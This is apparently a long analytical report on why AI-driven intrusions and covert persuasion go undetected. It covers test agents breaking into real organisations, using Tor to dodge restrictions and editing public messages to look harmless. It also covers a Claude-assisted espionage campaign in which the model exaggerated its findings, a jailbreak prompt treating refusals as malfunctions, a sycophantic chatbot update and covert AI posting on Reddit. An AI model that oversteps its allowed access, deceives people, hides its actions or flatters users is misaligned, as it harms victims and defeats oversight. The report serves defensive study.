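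AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, because Tor traffic is conspicuous. An ordinary connection to a website would not have stood out, since the agents had permission to use the internet. The agent turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. Staff found the other agents' unsanctioned actions only when they went through all 122 runs afterwards. AISI is now auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed, so the three-day lag in the one incident it knows about may not be typical.

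Some people outside AISI were suspicious, including the maintainer who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Like PyPI, these people could protect themselves without knowing that an AI was involved. But nobody dealing with the agent's false identities had an obvious way to trace them to AISI.

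### What the numbers allow

It is tempting to conclude that organisations don't notice when an AI agent breaks in. Anthropic's review offers two victims for which the answer is known, and neither had noticed. (Near its end, Anthropic's account says more broadly that "the affected organizations" had not detected the activity, but it had not yet heard from the third when it gave the details, so two is the safer count.)

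Two cases can rule out very little. Suppose that every organisation has the same chance *p* of detecting such a break-in, and that one organisation's success or failure tells us nothing about another's. The chance that both of two victims miss it is (1 − *p*)². The highest detection rate that fits the evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which two misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

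(1 − *p*)² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

So even if organisations detected 78% of such break-ins, two out of two victims would still miss them one time in twenty. If organisations detected 50%, this would happen one time in four. Five victims would all have to miss the intrusion to bring the upper bound on the detection rate below 50%, and 29 would have to miss it to bring the bound below 10%.

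The Indian cases would help if CERT-In had said how many there were. If "several" meant five, and none was also one of Anthropic's two, there would be seven misses and the upper bound would fall to about 35%. But CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the victims, and Anthropic has not said which countries its victims are in, so some organisations could appear in both counts. The same uncertainty affects Google's cases, because Claude and Gemini each attacked a real company that shared its name with one of Irregular's fictional ones, and the two real companies could be the same.

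The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and representative, and they are neither. All of Anthropic's and Google's incidents came from tests by one supplier with one underlying fault. The victims were also the organisations that the models entered, usually through weak passwords, exposed credentials or pages that should not have been public. An organisation that leaves its credentials in a public repository probably doesn't monitor its logins closely either. The research model that scanned about 9,000 targets broke into one, and some of the others may have noticed the scan and blocked it. Anthropic's count includes only organisations that a model got into, so it leaves out any that blocked an attempt.

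Relying on developers to report the cases adds another bias. If a victim notices an intrusion and traces it to the developer, the developer hears about it right away, so a later search has nothing to discover. If the victim notices but can't trace the intruder, it will probably treat the event as ordinary hacking, and the case becomes known as an AI incident only if the developer finds its own record of it. Searches by developers therefore tend to turn up the cases that victims missed. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, and leaving that case out because it was part of a different company's incident would make victims look worse at detecting intrusions than they are.

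The number of incidents is biased in the other direction. Developers chose whether to search and whether to publish what they found. Google said nothing until a newspaper asked. If an agent runs on an open-weight model and the victim misses the intrusion, nobody may count it. Searches that find nothing get less attention, although they are needed to estimate how common the problem is. For example, METR (2026) mentions in an introductory note to a post about other security matters that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

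AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 are also not comparable. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any unsanctioned action. Anthropic counted only completed break-ins, and its total includes every run in which Claude could have had access, whether or not it did.

Several organisations lost control of their data to an AI agent during tests by more than one developer, and did not know it until the developer told them. These cases show that victims cannot be relied on to find intrusions quickly, but not how often they fail to do so.

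### Recorded and noticed

Intrusions are commonly thought to be visible because computers keep logs, and Anthropic's transcripts did contain every command and much of the models' reasoning, including Opus 4.7's conclusion that it was attacking a real system. Anyone who read those passages in April would have had good reason to stop the test, but nobody read them until Anthropic learned from another company's accident what to look for.

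In some runs the model was the first to detect the intrusion. The research model stopped when it identified its target as real, and Google says Gemini did the same in all three of its intrusions. Stopping limited the damage but alerted nobody, and Google heard about the intrusions from Irregular two months or more later. If a model stops during a test of this kind without alerting a person, the only evidence is in the transcript. Anthropic has since installed a classifier meant to block escape attempts, end the task and alert a human. The company also asks outside testers to monitor their runs in a similar way.

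Victims may have had records as well, but an agent that logs in with an employee's valid password produces the same kind of entry as the employee would. Rajesh Chhabra, a manager at Acronis, told Business Standard that such access raises no alarm. Acronis sells security products, so he has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. To notice the intrusion, someone has to ask whether the employee would have logged in at that hour, from that address, to read those files.

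CERT-In warns AI companies that reviewing a transcript afterwards "can miss activity that a model's reasoning makes appear legitimate", and wants them to monitor agents as they work. Logs may also be deleted before anyone knows to check them. CERT-In advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days, but an organisation that kept them for exactly that long would have deleted its last logs of a January break-in by 30 July, before Anthropic found the fourth incident and could tell the victim to check them.

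## Criminals and spies using AI: who finds them

Developers could find the intrusions their own agents committed during tests because they held the transcripts. A criminal or spy who directs an agent will try to hide the transcript, or choose a model whose transcripts no company keeps. Outsiders have still found several such campaigns, usually because the attacker either used a model whose provider was monitoring its use or left files where anyone could read them.

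### GTG-1002, found by the model's provider

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Most of the other attempts presumably failed or stalled, although the report does not explain why.

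The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It told the public in November. Anthropic does not say whether any of the victims had noticed the intruder themselves.

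Anthropic could see the requests reaching Claude, so it knew an AI had taken part, but it had to estimate how much the people had done. It attributes 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Claude, based mainly on the volume and timing of the requests, which peaked at several per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target and writing and using an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

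Claude's mistakes slowed the group down because the operators had to check its claims. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An attempt to use a bad password would look to the target like any other failed login.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Critics rightly objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical details (such as network addresses, file fingerprints and domain names) that let other organisations search their systems for the same intruder. Without these, a company that suspected it was one of the 30 targets could not use the report to check, and independent researchers could not test Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share. The report also gives no evidence for its claim that China was responsible. Anthropic says it shared information privately with authorities, industry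 partners and affected organisations, which may have helped the victims but does not help anyone else assess the account.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Kutscher writes that his employer Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". In Mandiant's experience, most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, since a campaign with a handful of victims could be real and still be unusual. Mandiant also investigates mainly from the victim's side, where an AI is hard to recognise.

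Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise and connects one Russian espionage group with an operation that Microsoft had described independently in July 2026. It also reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. But the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators make those later cases easier to check, while the account of GTG-1002 still rests on Anthropic's word.

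### The PaperCut campaign, found twice

On 27 August 2026, the makers of PaperCut, a program that manages printing for schools and offices, published an advisory about serious flaws in it. Four days later, an attacker had AI agents compare the old and corrected versions to work out how to exploit the flaws. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours. By the evening of 2 September, the attacker had entered at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise, a security firm, could identify.

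GreyNoise's network of decoy systems had recorded attacks on other products from the same network address since early July, about eight weeks before the PaperCut campaign. But GreyNoise's summary of the case does not explain how the company saw the attacker's workspace in such detail. Its timeline includes the second at which the attacker created the workspace and the moment when the software prompted its operator for permission to continue.

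Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* suggests a likely explanation: GreyNoise may have read a directory that the attacker had left open to anyone on the internet. Blackpoint, which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, had stopped an intrusion into one customer's PaperCut server. Its staff traced the attack to the same address and found the directory there. It held the attacker's tools, target lists, results and working notes.

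Blackpoint published its findings on 9 September, nine days after the first break-in, and the files it recovered run to at least 3 September. It therefore found the directory three to nine days after the break-in. GreyNoise doesn't say when it made its own discovery. It worked with incident-response firms to notify victims, so many of them presumably learned of the intrusion from outsiders.

Much of the campaign failed. The attacker got administrator control over the whole network at only 12 of the victim organisations, and in at least one case a Cloudflare firewall blocked the attempt. Blackpoint recovered a file from 1 September in which the attacker's system had sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the attack did not produce the expected output file, in 60 the system could not create an administrator account, and in 56 PaperCut rejected a change to its settings. The rest were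 mostly timeouts. The attacker's software could retry failed targets for up to 100 rounds, so some of the 291 may be among the 440 successes.

The notes are also the best evidence that an AI was involved. Several describe work for "the user", and one records that the user had interrupted a long scan. GreyNoise reports that the agents used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of OpenAI's.

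The two firms differ in how much they attribute to AI. GreyNoise describes hundreds of AI agents that entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Blackpoint says the program that attacked up to 200 targets at once, the filters and the retry scripts were all conventional automation. It thinks the AI mainly helped to build and debug these tools. Blackpoint's explanation of the attack's speed seems better supported, because a conventional program can easily attack 11 servers in 26 seconds. But an attacker without AI would probably have needed more than four hours to write a program that worked.

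### Operation Snowball, found in a routine sweep

Malbear Labs, a security research group, regularly searches the internet for directories that people have left open by mistake. One of them contained more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent attacking a European telecommunications company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent had for more than two weeks been attacking the company and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. Malbear published its findings on 8 November 2026 and named the campaign Operation Snowball.

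The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, with a prompt of about 78,000 characters telling it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The operator wrote short messages in Chinese, such as "Go on" and "Stop", and otherwise checked in only occasionally. These transcripts are much stronger evidence of an AI intruder than the speed of an attack, because they show both the instructions and what the agent did in response.

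Security software on the telecommunications company's machines blocked an attempt to exploit a flaw in the Linux operating system. The agent tried something else without waiting for the operator. When the defences blocked a tool for moving traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. Blocks like these normally produce alerts for someone to read, but the published account does not say whether anyone at the company followed up on them.

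Malbear could read the agent's claims but apparently did not check them with the victims. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but it is unclear whether it copied them or whether it broke into all 13 hosted organisations. A transcript can prove that an AI took part, but the AI may exaggerate what it achieved, as Claude did when it made false claims to GTG-1002's operators.

### Why a victim's logs rarely reveal an AI

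A server's log typically records an account, a network address, a time and perhaps a command, but not whether a person or an AI agent chose the command. The tools often don't reveal this either, because people and AI agents can use the same ones. GTG-1002 relied mostly on publicly available programs for scanning networks and cracking passwords, and the PaperCut attacker had a library of similar programs.

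Speed is only weak evidence that an attacker used an AI agent, because people were using scripts to attack many computers at once long before such agents existed. Victims may also be unable to see it. The PaperCut attacker entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but none of them could have seen the intrusions into the other ten. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since an individual with an AI can now do work that once required a team. An investigator who finds an expertly run intrusion might therefore blame a foreign intelligence service when the intruder was one person using AI.

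Hugging Face recognised an AI from its behaviour, but its staff had also retrieved logs from a machine the agents were using outside the company. Most victims have no such access, and most of the published evidence comes from attackers' machines. AI applications leave logs of their users' prompts on the computers where they run, according to Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes Talos's study of logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that hackers had accidentally exposed. CloudSEK found another operation because its operator's entire home directory was open to the internet. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who installed both agents on a hijacked server. The server's owner copied their session logs before cleaning the machine.

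AI agents may leave more written evidence than human intruders. An agent often needs notes to continue its work in a later session, and Claude documented GTG-1002's attacks at every stage. But the attacker holds those notes, so researchers find them only when the attacker forgets to protect a directory or loses control of a machine. A careful spy would probably avoid both mistakes. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers use AI or how skilled the best of them are.

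### When there is no provider to notice

Anthropic discovered the group GTG-1002 because every request went through Anthropic's computers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no company could have noticed the pattern, banned the accounts or told the victims. Providers that watch for other kinds of misuse, such as questions about weapons, also can't see it when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

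DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download and also runs models for customers. The published accounts of the PaperCut campaign and Operation Snowball don't include where the attackers' models were running. If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek may have had the transcripts and could have looked for them. If they ran downloaded copies, the files they left exposed may have been the only transcripts. In the PaperCut case, the attacker's use of Codex would not by itself have let OpenAI see the requests, because Codex was sending them to another company's model.

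An attacker doesn't need to own a powerful computer to run a model privately. The news digest *2026-01-30 AI创业新闻* (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. The computers were in 130 countries and operated outside the safeguards and monitoring that commercial providers normally apply. An attacker might be able to use one of these machines, and its owner might notice only a larger electricity bill.

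Even a provider that monitors its model sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with another company's model. Attackers can also steal a customer's access key, making their requests appear to come from that customer. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

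### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Ordinary break-ins provide a baseline for judging how quickly AI-directed intrusions are detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that its consultants investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before being detected, up from 11 days in 2024. For espionage, the median was 122 days, or about 17 weeks, so the 12 to 16 weeks that one of Claude's test intrusions went unnoticed would not be unusual for a human spy.

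In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion. An outside organisation told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom demand. According to longform.social's account of the report, victims learned of the intrusion after a median of 25 days when an outside organisation told them, compared with nine days when they found it themselves.

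These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because an organisation usually hires investigators only after it knows or suspects that someone has broken in. An intrusion that nobody ever finds has no detection lag, so it cannot affect the median. Suppose Mandiant investigates 100 intrusions, and victims or outsiders had detected 50 of them within 14 days. If another 100 intrusions remain undiscovered, the share detected within 14 days is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Nobody can tell from Mandiant's data how many intrusions remain undiscovered.

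Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, stayed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time these victims discover the intrusion, they may have no record of how it began.

Blocked attempts are even less likely to reach investigators. If a firewall stops an attack, there is no stolen data to trace and no system to repair. Large organisations also block so many attempts that paying someone to study each one would cost too much. Mandiant warns that organisations looking only for high-impact attacks miss the minor infections that often precede them. In 2025, when one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handoff was 22 seconds.

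UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) shows what defenders miss when they ignore failed attacks. After a single human prompt, an agent chose its own targets and tried to exploit them. Ordinary, correct configuration stopped these attempts. When one product offered too few promising targets, the agent looked for flaws in more widely used ones. Researchers know this because they recovered the agent's session log. The targets' owners would have seen at most a few unsuccessful requests, with nothing to indicate that the sender was an AI attacking targets across the internet on its own initiative.

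Attackers, by contrast, have a strong reason to study their failures, and AI makes this easy. The PaperCut attacker's system sorted failures by cause and adjusted its tools. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report had agents check whether security products recognised its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did. In both cases the attacker could learn from a blocked attempt that the defender might never examine.

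Blackpoint is an encouraging exception. It stopped an attack on one customer, investigated its source and uncovered a campaign against hundreds of organisations. But Blackpoint's business is to investigate such attacks, and the attacker had left a directory open.

### Hours instead of days

CERT-In found criminals using freely available AI tools to break into Indian organisations for money. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that the time between entry and an attack's final impact had fallen from several days to a few hours, but does not give the number of cases compared. The PaperCut campaign makes the finding plausible. When that attacker actively pursued administrator control and got it, it took between five and 144 minutes.

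An employee who checks the logs every morning has several chances to stop an attack that takes several days, but will arrive too late to stop one that begins at midnight and takes three hours. Only automatic blocking or someone on call could intervene in time. Hugging Face responded after a weekend, which would have been far too late against an attacker who needed only a few hours.

Faster attacks could also make the detection figures look better. When criminals encrypt a company's files within hours of breaking in and demand a ransom, the company learns of the intrusion the same day. The median time to detection would fall even if nobody got better at noticing intruders before they did harm. Failed attempts would be no easier to detect, because the victim of a stalled attack never receives a ransom note.

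Attackers do not always move as fast as they could. The PaperCut attacker left some victims alone for days after breaking in, which gave GreyNoise and its partners time to warn organisations before the attacker returned. But in CERT-In's cases, criminals came back within days to organisations that had only partly fixed their weaknesses, and attacked them on a larger scale.

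## Persuasion its targets did not notice: a Reddit experiment and a flattering chatbot

A failed attempt to change someone's mind may leave only an ordinary-looking message, whereas a failed break-in usually leaves a log entry. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the AI was, but hiding its use also tested whether anyone would notice.

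### Four months on r/changemyview

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, describes how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The account usually waited about 15 minutes before posting the winner so the reply would not seem suspiciously fast. A researcher read every comment to check that it was harmless.

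The accounts often pretended to be people with relevant experience. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed an archive of the comments that the forum's moderators later released, and found that the AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of them.

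The archive holds 1,532 comments, but it may be incomplete, since the moderators cited about 1,700 and The Decoder reported 1,783. By any of these counts, the AI's comments were a tiny part of a forum that receives about 7,000 posts a day.

### What Reddit's filters caught

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to the researchers' own statement, as reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The user of a shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other members can't see their posts. The remaining 13 accounts carried on, posting 10 to 15 comments a day between them.

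A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). That fits the figure of 21 out of 34, or 62%. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the experiment, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. Both statements can be true because Reddit had detected most of the accounts but had not attributed them to anyone. A filter can identify an account as fake without revealing who runs it, whether an AI writes its comments or which other accounts belong to the same group.

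Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, ask whether 13 accounts survived because Reddit failed to detect them or because it chose not to act. Lee's statement suggests that detection failed. Either way, the bans did little to stop the operation. The researchers opened 34 accounts and 13 (38%) survived. If that rate holds, anyone can make up for the bans by opening more accounts.

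The forum's members did no better, according to the researchers' draft, which claims that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers could see public replies but not private suspicions. Readers who found a comment artificial might have scrolled past it, and the forum's strict civility rules may have discouraged them from accusing others of being machines. Still, many readers evidently took the accounts for worthwhile contributors, since the accounts collected over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

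The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on 26 April, almost six weeks later. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts. If the researchers had kept quiet, the 21 shadow-banned accounts would probably have passed for ordinary spam and the other 13 for people.

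The comments were public throughout. Jaidka and Ahmed found that, as a group, they cited outside sources more than human comments on the forum did, relied less on personal experience and expressed disagreement more openly. But the researchers knew in advance which comments to study. A member who read one well-sourced, argumentative reply would have had little reason to think a machine had written it, since plenty of people write that way.

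### How persuasive the comments were

On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of their system and counted the deltas.

| Version | What the AI had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another AI | 18% | 13–25% |
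| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | Training on past comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI's measured persuasion rate was three to six times that of the forum's human members. The human figure is an average over people who chose which posts to answer and when, not a randomised group, and the AI system skipped posts that required recent knowledge. The researchers say their results hold after adjusting for how quickly each comment appeared, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also discarded every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts, the percentages would be wrong.

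Alpert and Adams add that some of the people awarding deltas may themselves have been bots. A delta shows that someone found an argument good enough to acknowledge that day, but not whether they still held the new view a month later. The researchers never published the study, so it has not been through peer review.

The comparison between the three versions is more reliable because the researchers did randomise it. It gives no clear sign that profiling people helped, since the intervals for the personalised and generic versions overlap almost entirely.

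That profiling was also among the most criticised parts of the experiment. In instructions quoted by 404 Media, the researchers falsely told the profiling AI that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but they did neither. Alpert and Adams say that the researchers also never sought approval for the switch to personalised arguments. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether forum members would still trust that they were talking to people.

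The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. The second point is correct and explains why so little evidence of this kind exists. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. According to Retraction Watch, the university formally warned the lead researcher. The university later told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible for it.

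### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, the day before the moderators' announcement, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used. This time users noticed within days that the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. They shared examples of it praising absurd business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

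OpenAI published two reviews of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). Before the release, it had tested the model's mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests or answer badly in high-stakes situations. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The test results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

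Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because trial users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It also thinks that training the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, contributed to the problem.

User approval was therefore a poor test for this fault. People who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, which OpenAI counted as a sign of quality. The better the flattery worked on someone, the less likely they were to report it. The complaints presumably came from people who found the praise ridiculous.

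The chatbot's users had advantages that the members of r/changemyview lacked. They knew they were talking to an AI and could compare its answers with those of a week earlier. Millions of others received the same change at the same time, so a user who posted a strange answer quickly found people with similar ones. Forum members, by contrast, each read different arguments from different strangers.

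Users might not have noticed a milder version of the same fault. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading models approve of users' actions much more often than humans do. This approval made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship. The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update, but no one could tell from them how many people had acted on its flattery before then.

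### Why failed persuasion leaves so little to find

If the three versions on r/changemyview were used about equally often, roughly 400 of the 478 comments in the analysis won no delta. Each was a failed attempt at covert persuasion, but its reader saw only an unconvincing comment, and people don't usually report a stranger for making a weak argument. When the PaperCut attacker's tools failed to enter a server, the server could at least record an error or a refused request, whereas a reader who isn't persuaded does nothing that would reveal the attempt.

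Successful persuasion can be as hard to notice as failed persuasion. Someone who accepts an argument may remember the reasons but forget where they came from, and later defend the view as their own. On r/changemyview, users award a delta to a comment that changed their mind. Few other places have such a record, and in a private conversation with a chatbot the only sign may be a friendlier reply.

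This weakens the argument that clumsy early attempts will serve as a warning. GPT-4o's flattery shows that people notice crude manipulation, at least when they know an AI is involved and can compare experiences. But a competent attempt can also fail because the reader already has a firm opinion, and that failure would not attract attention.

### Harm that builds up in private

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot says her anger is understandable. The next evening it agrees that her sister has often let her down, and a week later it says she deserves people who appreciate her. After two months, she has stopped answering her sister's calls and talks mostly to the chatbot. A reviewer who read only one of these answers would probably find it kind and unremarkable.

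*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a real death. In 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas. Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a system that checks each answer separately can miss the danger. They recommend that companies assess whole sessions and pass signs of danger to a person. Even that might not be enough for the woman in the example, because each evening's conversation would look harmless on its own.

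The boy's case became public about eight months after his death, when his mother sued the company. Other families have sued AI companies, and the lawsuits have revealed conversations that only the user and the provider could otherwise have read. Mengesha and colleagues note that the conversations in the reported cases often ran to thousands of messages. But a family usually looks for the conversations only after something terrible has happened. The woman who no longer speaks to her sister has no reason to sue, and her sister may never learn about the chatbot.

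In one case, the provider itself seems to have detected the danger. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' figure is right, the failure came after detection, as it did in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents and let the test continue.

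Lawsuits rarely establish whether a chatbot caused a death. The complaint gives one side's account, and the person was often in distress before they began talking to the chatbot. Transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged someone or failed to send them to help, but not what that person would have done without it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases against them. Settlements compensate families, but leave no court ruling on what caused the harm.

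### Counting users in distress

Providers can see far more conversations than the courts can. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues still relied on this figure in 2026, and noted that Google had published nothing comparable for its Gemini chatbot by May of that year. They put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If the share had not changed, nearly 1.3 million people would have had such conversations each week.

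Mengesha and colleagues used the same percentage to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who raise suicide or self-harm. They assumed the percentage applies to every major chatbot and combined it with OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave an undesired answer.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
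| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

These rough estimates suggest that the total number of bad responses grew even though the average conversation became safer. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had chosen for being challenging, so applying the results to all conversations probably makes the chatbots look worse than they were. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives only a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data support no clear classification.

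Public records contain almost none of these conversations. After removing duplicates and general reports about chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD's incident monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the conversations they estimate took place did not end in a death, so the database was unlikely to include them. But anyone who relied on it would see a few tragedies and could not tell how many similar conversations had ended without one.

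OpenAI's percentage doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. A service with 850 million weekly users would have many in distress even if it helped all of them, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal. Researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the chatbot, or none, and follow them for months to learn whether it makes things worse. OpenAI had the start of such a comparison in April 2025, when it gave the flattering update to some users before others, but it measured whether they liked the update.

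## Covert influence campaigns: accounts found, effects unmeasured

The Zurich researchers eventually told Reddit's moderators what they had done. People who run an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, have no reason to confess, so somebody else has to find them. Some operators make this easy. The Decoder reports that in the first campaigns OpenAI exposed, in 2024, some operators accidentally posted system messages that identified their text as AI-generated. Two more recent campaigns were discovered because of what their operators asked ChatGPT to do.

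### A status report on a smear campaign

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

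The report included a hashtag the campaign had launched, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside cartoons of Takaichi. Many of the accounts were created in late October, so this campaign was days old when the user described it to ChatGPT.

The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. Some of this matched activity from 2023, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, so parts of the effort had run for more than two years. Meta and OpenAI had already exposed some of it, but the user's reports showed how the operators planned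 and assessed their work.

OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts. According to the user, the operators ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. If the user had polished the reports with one of those, OpenAI would have had no lead. By the user's count, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. But platforms can remove accounts without learning who runs them, as Reddit did when it banned most of the Zurich researchers' accounts.

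### A think tank with borrowed scholars

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website dates from February 2025, and OpenAI exposed it in August 2026, 18 months later. OpenAI knows of no earlier report about the campaign.

The investigation began with social media posts written by ChatGPT. The people who generated them gave it instructions in Russian and told it to hide any clue that they were Russian. The posts led OpenAI's investigators to the website, which claimed to have Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of the 36 articles they checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's former governing parties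 "the Svetofor coalition" instead of "the traffic-light coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light".

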